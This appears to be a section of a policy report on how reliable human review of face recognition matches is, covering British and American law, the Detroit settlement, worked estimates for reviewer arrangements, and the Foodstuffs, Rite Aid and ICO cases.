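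### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses the reviewer more directly. It defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The definition applies to companies and, through a parallel set of rules, to the police.

The Act loosened the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept tighter ones for biometric data used to identify people. A number-plate system can therefore make significant decisions automatically, provided that those affected can learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. The police may automate a significant decision that uses face recognition only if the law requires or authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, which almost nobody on a watchlist will have done.

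The word "meaningful" requires the reviewer to do something close to exercising judgment, rather than just take part. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each match and approves it regardless of the pictures would probably fail this test, because they contribute nothing to the decision. The force would then be making automated decisions, and all the restrictions on those would apply, even though its procedures included a human reviewer.

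The Act has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't say how long a review should take or what a reviewer must examine, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Second, for the police, the restrictions cover only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, so a force could argue that they don't apply when a reviewer's approval just sends an officer to talk to someone. That argument is stronger for a two-minute conversation than for a stop like Thompson's, in which officers threatened to arrest him.

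### The planned British legislation

Britain still has no law specifically for police face recognition, but the government plans to introduce one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November in response to a public consultation, promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body that can enforce standards. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* adds that this body could pause deployments, and that forces would have to show evidence from independent bias tests. The testing requirement would put part of *Bridges* into statute.

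The consultation received 13,845 responses, and many respondents argued that police should use the technology only when there is a demonstrable need and less intrusive methods would not work. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* quotes the government as agreeing that any use must be necessary and proportionate. But the government does not want the seriousness of the crime to be the only test, and it plans to use live facial recognition for general immigration enforcement.

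The legislation is meant to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but wants to know which rules will be in the law itself and which in a code of practice. The choice could make a large difference to reviewers. Big Brother Watch objects that codes offer "little legal accountability if breached", and an instruction to examine each match properly would be easy to ignore if breaking it had no consequences. Webster has also seen forces run live deployments differently, and a single binding standard might reduce that variation.

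### American limits on arrest

The strongest rule on evidence in the United States came from a wrongful arrest in Detroit. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving licence photograph with a poor image from the shop's security camera. A security contractor had then picked him from a photographic line-up, but she had not seen the theft and, like the software, could only compare his photograph with the footage.

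Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules that a federal court could enforce for four years. Their main terms are:

- Police may not arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result.
- They may not put someone in a line-up based solely on such a result, and need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime first.
- A match followed by a line-up identification is not enough to seek an arrest warrant.
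- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for some ethnic groups.
- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant.

Detectives must also document the independent evidence, and a supervisor must review it, according to Eurasia Review. The article suggests testing any such case by removing the software's suggested name from the file and seeing what evidence still connects the person to the offence.

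The Detroit terms don't depend much on the quality of the reviewer. If someone approves a false match in two seconds, the police still need evidence that doesn't come from the suspect's face. The supervisor could be just as careless, but would at least be checking whether the documents contain independent evidence.

Two states have put weaker versions of this into law. Washington's 2020 statute bars police from using a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines this as review by people who have the required training and the authority to alter the decision. The two-second reviewer could meet both conditions without looking at the pictures properly.

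Under Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, a match also can't be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification. Police can rely on a match if they have additional, independently established evidence. The word "independently" should make it harder to count a line-up based on the match as additional evidence, but the law doesn't exclude such line-ups as plainly as the Detroit settlement does.

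All these limits concern arrests and warrants. US police can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. A rule about arrests would therefore not necessarily protect a passer-by whom officers stopped after a false live alert.

### Have these rules prevented wrongful arrests?

There isn't yet good evidence that legal rules on human review have prevented wrongful arrests. A prevented arrest leaves little evidence, but researchers can at least examine known wrongful arrests to see which rules would have applied.

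A rule against arrest on a match alone would have done little to prevent arrests where a witness had also picked the suspect from a line-up, as happened in Jalil Richardson's case and most of the others on the ACLU's list. The Detroit terms would have ruled out those arrests unless police also had independent evidence, so they are much more promising than a ban on relying "solely" on the software.

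In 2019, Detroit adopted a policy that treated a match only as an investigative lead. With that policy in place, its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023 for a carjacking she had not committed. The software had suggested her, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a line-up. The settlement would have required evidence from another source.

It is too early to judge the settlement by counting new cases. Detroit had three publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the five years before the settlement. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next two years would be about 30% even if the new rules had no effect.

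Cases also take time to become public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest on a Maryland warrant did not become public for nearly five years, so a wrongful arrest made after Maryland's law took effect might not be known for several more years.

The audit that Detroit agreed to could provide better evidence because it starts from police warrant files and does not rely on innocent people coming forward. It could show how many past warrants rested on a match and a line-up. If the department then counted how often supervisors refused a warrant under the new rules, and later found out who had committed those crimes, it could directly measure how many wrongful arrests the rules prevented and how many guilty suspects were caught later because of them.

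## Which working arrangements make human review more reliable?

The Detroit settlement limits the damage a careless reviewer can do, because it requires police to have evidence from another source before they make an arrest. Organisations can also improve the review itself by changing what reviewers see, choosing better reviewers, asking two people instead of one, or testing whether reviewers are paying attention. Researchers have tried some of these changes with people comparing faces. The evidence for others comes from a few field records or from practice in other kinds of work.

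### Faces before scores and records

A reviewer who sees a high similarity score before the faces may then look at the faces for reasons to agree with it. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament, the scores shown to operators can lead to confident misidentifications. The simplest remedy is to show the score only after the reviewer has compared the two faces and recorded an answer.

Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first answer would probably help modestly. If a score sways people as much as the "same person" label did in Howard and colleagues' experiment, hiding it would prevent about six wrong acceptances in every 100 false matches. Recording a first answer also protects little if the reviewer can change it without explanation, as Mueller and colleagues' volunteers could, so a switch from "different" to "same" should require a written reason or a second opinion.

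Hiding the score is easy, but a reviewer handling live alerts still knows that the software found a match. The only way to avoid this is to mix in pairs that the software did not match, which is one reason to include test pairs among the real alerts.

The same screen can also hide the listed person's name and criminal record. Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers favoured the candidate with a criminal past, though they were choosing from a candidate list, not reviewing a live alert. Past offences can't show whether two photographs are of the same person, so a reviewer loses nothing by not knowing them.

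Some of the record helps reviewers compare the faces. Edakoth and colleagues point out that people can use scars, marks and tattoos that an algorithm may ignore, so a note of these should stay visible, along with the date of the watchlist photograph. Officers need the rest of the record before they approach anyone who may be violent. Records can also expose a mistake. Police files on Shaun Thompson's brother, for example, helped to end Thompson's stop. Someone should therefore read the full record after a reviewer accepts the facial match, and check for anything that contradicts it.

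### Choosing and training reviewers

People differ so much at comparing faces that choosing the right reviewer may improve reliability more than any change to the screen. The untrained volunteers who judged the closest lookalikes accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones, a sensitivity (d′) of 1.24. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who accepted the same share of true matches would accept only about 6% of false ones.

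Job titles are a poor guide to who reviews matches accurately. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) note in *Unlocking the power of partnership* that novices occasionally beat experts. A test is a better guide if it is long enough. With only 40 false matches, a reviewer who catches 36 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 76% to 97%. Employers also need to repeat the test, because some of the best scorers on any one day were lucky.

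The evidence on training is less clear. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the benefit depends on the method, and telling inexperienced people to focus on particular facial features can make them more accurate. But a live reviewer may not have time to compare features carefully.

Training can also teach staff that alerts may be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, found that the company had not given its staff this warning. Staff followed, confronted and searched customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid also used poor-quality photographs, so nobody can tell how much of the harm better training would have prevented.

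### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer is meant to catch the false matches that the first one accepts. If each reviewer accepts 21% of false matches and both must accept before anyone acts, about 4% get through (0.21 × 0.21). If each accepts 67% of true matches, only about 45% get through (0.67 × 0.67). Adding the second reviewer therefore prevents about four-fifths of the wrongful approaches that remain after the first review, but also about a third of the correct ones.

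This calculation assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when they look at the same two photographs. A close lookalike who fools the first reviewer will probably fool the second, and a shadow that hides a scar hides it from both. If *a* is the chance that a reviewer accepts a particular pair, the chance that two equally skilled reviewers both accept it is *a*². Across many pairs, this comes to

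(average of *a*)² + variance of *a*.

The variance in acceptance rates is zero only if every pair is equally hard to judge. Suppose instead that a fifth of false matches are close lookalikes, which 65% of reviewers accept, and that 10% of reviewers accept each of the others. The average is still 21%, but two reviewers would both accept about 9% of false matches, about twice the 4.4% we get by squaring the average. True matches vary too. If 90% of reviewers recognise the easier half and 44% recognise the harder half, two reviewers would both accept 50% of them instead of 45%.

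| Arrangement | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 67% | 21% |
| Two must accept, with unrelated mistakes | 45% | 4% |
| Two must accept, with some pairs harder than others | 50% | 9% |
| One equally skilled reviewer with a stricter criterion | 50% | 11% |

The results in the last two rows are close. On these assumptions, a two-person rule helps mostly because it is stricter, and an organisation could get nearly the same result by telling one reviewer to reject more matches.

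A second reviewer adds less if they know the first one's answer, which can sway them as much as a computer's verdict can. The two should therefore answer separately, as the EU's two-person rule requires. The second review doubles the staff time, but it doesn't delay the decision if both reviewers work at the same time on separate screens.

Averaging two reviewers' ratings also works better than requiring both to accept a match. Each reviewer rates the two images on a scale from "certain they are different" to "certain they are the same", and the system averages the ratings. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, averaging would raise sensitivity by a factor of √2, from 1.24 to about 1.76. They could then still accept 67% of true matches while accepting about 9% of false ones instead of 21%. Close lookalikes reduce this gain too, but averaging doesn't reject a true match merely because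 one reviewer was slightly unsure.

### The two-person check in New Zealand supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, used a two-person check when it tried live recognition in 25 shops from February to September 2024. The cameras looked for people who had been violent or abusive, or had otherwise caused serious trouble in the same shop. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, the system produced 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 as matches.

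Staff did not confirm 31% of the alerts, so they were evidently not approving everything. It is safer to read the threshold, which the company raised from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, as a similarity score than as the "likelihood of the images matching", which is how the regulator describes it. If it were a likelihood, no more than about one alert in ten should have been wrong, although some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct.

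RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff approached nine people they had misidentified and asked two of them to leave. RNZ (2024) reported that about half of the alerts, or roughly 870, led to an approach. On those figures, staff approached the wrong person about 1% of the time.

The true share of wrongful approaches could be higher. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* objects that nobody established the identity of people whom staff did not speak to. Mary Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's full report, which estimates that the check failed in up to 13 cases. In another 31 cases, staff approached someone but did not record a match, and in 73 more the notes were unclear. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures.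 That is fair as an upper limit, but a missing note doesn't mean that staff had the wrong person. If all 31 people approached without a recorded match were misidentified, the share of wrongful approaches would be nearly 5%.

The inquiry attributed the nine misidentifications to human error. The 13 failures include cases where staff approached someone before two people had checked the match. Better training for second reviewers can't prevent such cases, because the alert never reaches them, but software can if it withholds the alert from guards until two people have responded.

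The trial can't show how much the second reviewer contributed, because every shop used two reviewers and the threshold changed during the trial. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) still relies heavily on human checks. It explains that developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, so human checks are needed in case it makes more mistakes with Māori and Pacific people. But two reviewers from the same ethnic group might both struggle to recognise faces from other groups.

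Foodstuffs North Island has kept the system and tightened some of the rules. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets the match threshold at 93%. Two trained staff must confirm each match before anyone acts on it, and two must also check each new watchlist entry. Staff review the entries every three months and can remove those that cause too many false alerts. The procedure doesn't specify whether the two staff make their decisions separately.

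It also deletes the image behind each alert at midnight and keeps a written record for three years. This protects the shopper's privacy, but an auditor a week later can see that two people confirmed a match but can't check whether the faces looked alike. Keeping a small random sample of images for longer, under tight access rules, would let someone measure the reviewers' accuracy.

### Averaging people with the machine

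Phillips and colleagues tested whether a person's rating becomes more accurate when averaged with a face recognition network's score. They used existing answers from 73 people: 27 forensic examiners, 32 students, and 14 untrained people attending a meeting on face identification. Each person had rated 84 pairs of photographs on a five-point scale, with 30 seconds per pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The researchers converted the network's similarity scores to the same scale and averaged the human and network ratings for each pair. The participants never saw the network's scores, so the scores couldn't influence their ratings.

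Accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine scored 0.947.

Averaging the person's and the machine's judgements helped most when the two were about equally good. It still helped, on the whole, when the person scored up to 0.092 lower, so someone who scored 0.855 could improve on a machine that scored 0.947. Beyond that gap, most people made the result worse than the machine's alone. This is because people and machines make different mistakes, so someone who scores a little lower can still correct some of the machine's, but someone who scores much lower adds more mistakes than they correct.

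The researchers repeated the analysis on a second test, with 184 people, 20 difficult pairs and a different network. They also paired people with each other, without a machine, either at random or by a calculation that found the set of pairs with the highest average accuracy.

| Arrangement | First test, average accuracy | Second test, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
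| Every person averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Machine averaged only with people close to its accuracy, and used alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people paired for the best result | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Averaging the machine's judgments with every person's raised the average score in the first test and lowered it in the second. Even in the first test, about a quarter of the people lowered the result below the machine's own score. The gap at which people stopped being useful was 0.188 in the second test, twice as large as in the first, so neither figure is suitable as a general rule.

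The results for the selective arrangements are probably too favourable because Phillips and colleagues used the same pairs to measure each person's ability, choose the cut-off and calculate the final accuracy. An employer would have to select people on one test and then have them judge new faces, where some would do less well. The network in the first test also dates from 2015. If a modern algorithm scored 0.999 on photographs of that kind, a human partner could add almost nothing.

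Averaging the machine's score with the reviewer's rating may add little for live alerts, because the reviewer sees only pairs that the machine has already scored highly. An average could also override a reviewer who is certain that the faces are different, which conflicts with giving that person the authority to reject a match. Averaging looks more promising for investigative searches, where examiners have time to rate every candidate before they see any scores. Even there, a high average should not override an examiner's clear rejection.

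### Planting false matches

Organisations can't tell how alert their reviewers are when false matches almost never occur. Airports have the same problem with weapons in luggage. Their X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener that it was a test, whether or not they reported the weapon, and records any miss. Supervisors can therefore measure each screener's detection rate during ordinary work, and screeners see weapons more often than they would in passengers' bags alone.

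A face recognition system could occasionally plant a test alert that pairs photographs of two different people who look alike and have agreed to have their photographs used. The system would intercept the reviewer's answer so that no officer went looking for someone who was not there.

Planting known false matches among real alerts would let a police force measure much more precisely how often reviewers catch errors. London's 13 false alerts in eight months are too few to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within 20 percentage points, even if the force knew how reviewers had answered every one. One planted false match for every nine of its 2,372 real alerts would have added about 260 tests, enough to measure the same rate to within about five points.

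Police already have simpler measures, but these show little about the reviewer. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) proposes officer precision, the share of matches that turned out to be correct, counting only those where someone established the truth. In the London trials of 2018 and 2019, it was 8 out of 22, or 36%. That figure was informative then, but with today's software a reviewer who approved every match without checking it would score over 99%.

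Planted tests may also make reviewers better, but this is less certain. With the airport method, an employer can run such tests without stopping the work, but spotting a gun is a different task from noticing that two similar faces belong to different people. Planting false matches more often ought to help, but one in ten may be too few, because Papesh and Goldinger's participants still missed nearly half of the false pairs at that rate.

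If the planted test pairs look less alike than real false matches, reviewers will seem better than they are. One way to match the difficulty is to choose pairs by how strict a threshold they would pass, as Edakoth and colleagues did. Some planted pairs must show the same person, or reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The system should drop a test as soon as a real alert arrives, because the person on the concourse may move on before a reviewer responds.

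### Time to look and authority to refuse

At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a person covers 42 metres in 30 seconds. Placing officers about 40 metres past the cameras, instead of beneath them as at Stratford, therefore gives reviewers about 30 seconds to look at the pictures, but more people are lost in the crowd.

The workload is less of an obstacle. In the earlier example, where 100,000 people pass by and 20 of them are on a list of 1,800 images, the system sends about 20 alerts. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer could check them all in about ten minutes.

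Reviewers' authority to reject an alert matters just as much, as the events at Romford and the Baltimore school showed. A rejection should close the alert on every device, and nobody else should receive the alert before the reviewers have decided. Even a description sent out "just to keep an eye on" someone should wait, because officers may treat it as an instruction to stop that person. Under this rule, a wanted person will sometimes get away, as would have happened twice in the London trials.

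Supervisors can weaken a reviewer's authority without changing any rule. If they ask reviewers to explain every rejection but never an acceptance, reviewers will learn that accepting is less trouble. Asking for a short reason in both cases avoids this and takes a few seconds.

### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Every arrangement so far relies on how people look. Corroboration from a timesheet or bank record protects an innocent lookalike because those records don't depend on appearance. In the two-reviewer example, 65% of reviewers accept the closest lookalikes, so two reviewers would both accept 42% of them. Suppose a check on where the suspect was at the time fails to clear one innocent person in five. One reviewer followed by that check would leave 13% of the closest lookalikes under suspicion. The one-in-five rate is invented, but the check would do better than a second reviewer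 as long as it failed less than 65% of the time.

The wrongful arrests described earlier are the main evidence that corroboration makes review more reliable. Christopher Gatlin's is among the clearest cases. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the search used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and that police steered the injured security guard to identify Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper. He spent 17 months in jail. These cases show which steps investigators left out, but not how often corroboration stops a wrongful arrest.

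Checking an alibi takes time, and a guilty suspect may use that time to leave or destroy evidence. Some innocent people were at home alone and can't prove it. Police should therefore treat a confirmed alibi as strong evidence against the match, but should not treat the lack of one as evidence for it.

### Testing the threshold, the algorithm and the reviewer together

Organisations usually test the parts of the system separately, which can lead a buyer to make the wrong choice. The National Physical Laboratory measures how often software finds people on a watchlist and how often it wrongly flags others. According to Edakoth and colleagues, the international standards for biometric testing do not cover human review.

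A buyer who compares algorithms only by their number of false alerts, ignoring human review, may choose the one that leads to more wrongful approaches. For example, a station might get ten false alerts a week from the algorithm whose closest lookalikes fooled 29% of Edakoth's volunteers, and 14 from one whose lookalikes fooled 17%. If reviewers were fooled at the same rates, the first algorithm would lead to 2.9 wrongful approaches a week and the second to 2.4.

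The choice of threshold can matter even more. The table applies the laboratory's rates for the Corsight algorithm to 100,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on a list of 1,800 images. The reviewer accepts 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones.

| Threshold and review | Listed people referred to an officer | Other people referred to an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 50, no review | 18.4 | 5.3 |
| 50, one reviewer | 12.3 | 1.1 |
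| 60, no review | 17.4 | 0.5 |
| 60, one reviewer | 11.7 | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 works better than adding this reviewer, on both measures. A real reviewer would probably do better than this one on ordinary true matches, but worse on the closer lookalikes that remain at 60. Only a test with the actual threshold, algorithm and staff can show the net effect. It needs recorded alerts from the chosen software at two or three thresholds, with known identities.

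### A specification for one station

The table shows how the arrangements might fit together at a station where 100,000 people a day pass the cameras and about 20 of them are on the watchlist. In the last column, "direct" means someone has measured the effect with faces, "indirect" means the evidence comes from a different task or setting, and "judgment" means the choice is based on reasoning.

| Choice | Reason | Evidence |
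|---|---|---|
| A list of at most 1,800 people who are likely to use the station | Ten times as many names would bring about ten times as many false alerts | Indirect: the laboratory scaled its results down from a longer list |
| Two staff check each entry, and nobody is listed because of a face search alone | Reviewers can't see from the faces that an entry is wrong | Indirect: individual cases |
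| Corsight's algorithm at a threshold of 55, with a joint test of 60 before opening | At 55 it found 89% of listed people, with about one false alert per 57,000 others | Direct for the software, none yet for software and reviewers together |
| Reviewers chosen by a long test on false matches from the same algorithm | People differ widely in ability | Direct for the differences, indirect for performance at work |
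| Faces first, then the score, name and record | Labels and criminal records can sway a reviewer | Indirect: experiments with labels and candidate lists |
| Two reviewers rate each pair at the same time, unseen by each other, and the system averages the ratings | Averaging loses fewer true matches than requiring two acceptances | Direct, on photographs without live alerts |
| Either reviewer can end the alert by answering "certain they are different" | A person who is sure must be able to refuse | Judgment |
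| Thirty seconds per alert, with officers at least 40 metres past the camera | Hurried people make more mistakes | Direct for the effect of deadlines, judgment for the figures |
| Officers receive nothing until both reviewers have answered | Early messages started stops that reviewers then rejected | Direct: observation of the London trials |
| One planted pair for every real alert, half of them false matches | Real false matches are too rare to measure or to keep reviewers alert | Indirect: airport screening |
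| Before any arrest, the officer confirms the person's identity and that the entry is still valid | A correct match can still lead to an out-of-date entry | Indirect: individual cases |
| Deployments pause if reviewers catch fewer than 75% of planted false matches, or if officers stop anyone without two recorded answers | Someone must act on what the tests find | Judgment |

Biometric Update reports that Essex Police paused its deployments of recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. A written rule for when to pause would make that decision depend less on whoever is in charge at the time.

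With the planted pairs included, the total is about 40 pairs a day, which would take each reviewer 20 minutes, so the same two people could serve several stations. About three in ten of the pairs they see would be false, compared with fewer than one in ten without the planted pairs. After 25 days they would have judged about 250 planted false matches, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about five percentage points.

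If the chosen reviewers each have a sensitivity of 2 and together accept 90% of true matches, about 16 of the 20 listed people would reach an officer each day. At best, if their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would let through 6% of false matches, or one wrongful approach every nine or ten days. At worst, if they always made the same mistakes, they would let through 24%, or one every two or three days. The planted tests would show within the first month which rate was closer to the truth.

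## Who is answerable when a reviewed match turns out to be wrong?

Even with every arrangement in that specification in place, officers at the station would approach the wrong person once every two to ten days. Up to six parties contribute to such a mistake: the software vendor, whoever sets the threshold, the owner of the watchlist, the reviewer, the officer, and the organisation in command.

### A false match in a pharmacy

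The Federal Trade Commission sued Rite Aid, the US pharmacy chain, in December 2023 over its use of face recognition. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) describes an alert that matched a Black woman with a watchlist picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the match was wrong.

The staff look most at fault, because anyone who compared the two pictures should have seen the mistake. But other people had made decisions that led to the alert, as the FTC's allegations about the whole programme show.

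| Party | What it controls | What the FTC alleges about Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How well the software tells faces apart, and what buyers learn about its errors | The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification |
| Whoever sets the threshold | How alike two faces must be to set off an alert | Rite Aid chose the threshold with its vendors but did not measure false alerts during its pilot |
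| Watchlist owner | Who goes on the list, with what picture and for how long | Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and often used poor pictures |
| Reviewer | Whether to accept the match | Shop staff generally saw both pictures but had no training in comparing faces |
| Officer | What happens to the person | The same shop staff asked customers to leave or called the police |
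| Commanding organisation | Instructions, training, records and whether to keep using the system | Rite Aid did not track how often alerts were wrong |

We can't divide the blame by the percentage of wrongful approaches each party could have prevented, because different changes could have prevented the same approach. In the earlier example, 100,000 passers-by, a list of 18,000 images and a reviewer who accepts 21% of false matches lead to about 3.7 wrongful approaches. Cutting the list to a tenth of its length would prevent 90% of them. Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would prevent 71%, and so would a reviewer who accepted only 6% of false matches. These percentages add up to 232%.

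A more practical rule is to make the organisation running the cameras answerable to the flagged person for the whole mistake, because it is the only party with some control over the list, the threshold, the staff and the contract. The organisation can then hold its staff and suppliers responsible according to what each knew and could have changed.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed despite having had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

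One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters. Two weeks later, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but thinks that explaining it only by their mistakes leaves out most of the causes.

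In a more recent example that is closer to a reviewer's work, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a backup driver was supposed to be watching the road. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

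Elish also gives a case in which the manufacturer took most of the blame instead of the operators. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. Its software had plainly malfunctioned, and the accidents became news only after months of investigation. She therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the system has worked as designed.

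A false match usually meets the second condition. Any threshold lets some false matches through, so an individual one looks like something the reviewer should have caught. Rite Aid's second vendor put this expectation into its alerts, which described each match as "probable" and added "Discretion is advised". The staff had no training in how to use that discretion.

Press coverage of wrongful arrests fits Elish's argument less well. Headlines about the arrests of Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury blamed AI or face recognition rather than a particular officer. Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how people perceived them, so her work can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

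### Does a reviewer make a poor system look safe?

Adding a reviewer can also help an organisation justify a system before anything goes wrong. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give false reassurance. This makes faulty tools easier to adopt and lets vendors and public bodies avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

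Evidence on face matching only partly supports the first step. Untrained volunteers caught most false matches but also rejected many true ones, and nobody has measured how well London's more lenient reviewers do. The second step has some support in Britain, where police leaders lowered the threshold for national database searches and so left investigators with more false matches to catch. But the Court of Appeal refused to accept human review as a substitute for checking the software for bias.

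A review requirement makes things worse, as Green fears, if the public body would otherwise abandon or repair a faulty system. But if the body would otherwise let the system act alone, even a mediocre reviewer prevents some wrongful stops.

Green would require public bodies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification democratically before the body could adopt the system. For a police force, this would mean testing its reviewers with the actual software before first deploying it.

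### What a named decision-maker needs

Defenders of human review can reply that a decision is easier to challenge when someone has to explain it. In Robert Dillon's lawsuit, for example, his lawyers can compare the officer's warrant application with what the officer allegedly knew, including the phone call and the plate search he left out. If software alone had produced the application, they would have no officer to question about those omissions.

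But a name helps only if the person could have made a different decision. Otherwise it mainly tells everyone whom to blame. A reviewer needs the power to:

- reject a match and stop the response on every device;
- ask for a better picture or the reason for the listing, even if the person walks away in the meantime;
- suspend a watchlist entry that keeps causing false matches;
- pause the deployment when alerts arrive too quickly to check.

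The reviewer also needs to know how old the watchlist picture is, how often that entry has caused false matches, where the software tends to make mistakes, and what happened after earlier decisions.

Rite Aid's staff were to act on a match only if they believed it was accurate, so they had formal authority to reject one, but they had little to help them use it. They generally didn't see the similarity score, even after deciding, so a borderline match looked the same as a strong one. The company also told them to call out the listed person's name before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most entries had no name.

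A code that auditors and courts can trace to the reviewer is enough to hold that person to account, without making their name public and exposing them to abuse.

### What the FTC required of Rite Aid

Each watchlist entry came with an instruction. Most were "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Others were to observe the person and offer customer service, to escort them to the pharmacy counter, or to alert the police. Even when the instruction was only to observe or serve someone, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

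The clearest failure involved a single picture that a shop in the Bronx added to the watchlist on 16 May 2020. By July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded the outcome of fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match, but the entry stayed active. Across all entries, staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, although company policy required one.

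Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said the programme was a pilot in a limited number of shops, CBS News reported. According to the complaint, one entry set off alerts in more than 130 shops within five days. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided whether they are true.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. If the company uses it after that, or uses another biometric security system in the meantime, it must:

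- test the system before use and every year, in realistic conditions that take account of what staff do;
- train staff every year to judge whether a match is wrong and to recognise automation bias;
- record, for each match, any finding that it was wrong and any action staff took;
- review the watchlist every month and remove pictures linked to two or more wrong matches;
- stop using the system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the matches are likely to be accurate.

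These duties address most of the alleged failures, but a monthly review is slow. One bad entry that triggered alerts as often as the Bronx picture did could cause about 400 in a month. Software could suspend an entry as soon as staff recorded a second wrong match.

The settlement included no financial penalty. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the regulator's best tools for obtaining money.

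### What the Information Commissioner found

Data protection law requires British police to use people's images lawfully, fairly and proportionately, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025) pointed out when it announced an audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces. In August 2026 the ICO published a report on its audits of five forces, which produced 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The forces accepted all of them at least partially.

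The ICO made 29 recommendations to the Metropolitan Police. That doesn't necessarily mean the force did worse than average, because the recommendations to the five forces covered good practice as well as legal compliance, and the count doesn't reflect how serious each failing was.

Across the five forces, the ICO called for improvements in three areas that affect who is answerable:

- **Oversight:** forces need clear senior responsibility, and staff need to understand their own roles.
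- **Training:** staff who use the technology need better preparation.
- **Records:** forces need to know what personal information they use, where it came from and whom they share it with.

Poor records could leave a police force unable to explain how someone got onto a watchlist. Colin McMahon, for example, would have needed that explanation to challenge the reason for his arrest. Clear roles also matter more as the technology spreads. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports deputy commissioner Emily Keaney's warning that more forces are adopting live recognition without experience of using it in public places.

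The ICO audited the Essex and Leicestershire forces, and its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called for routine tests for discriminatory results, including those caused by who is on the watchlist. None of the published findings measures how often reviewers catch false matches.

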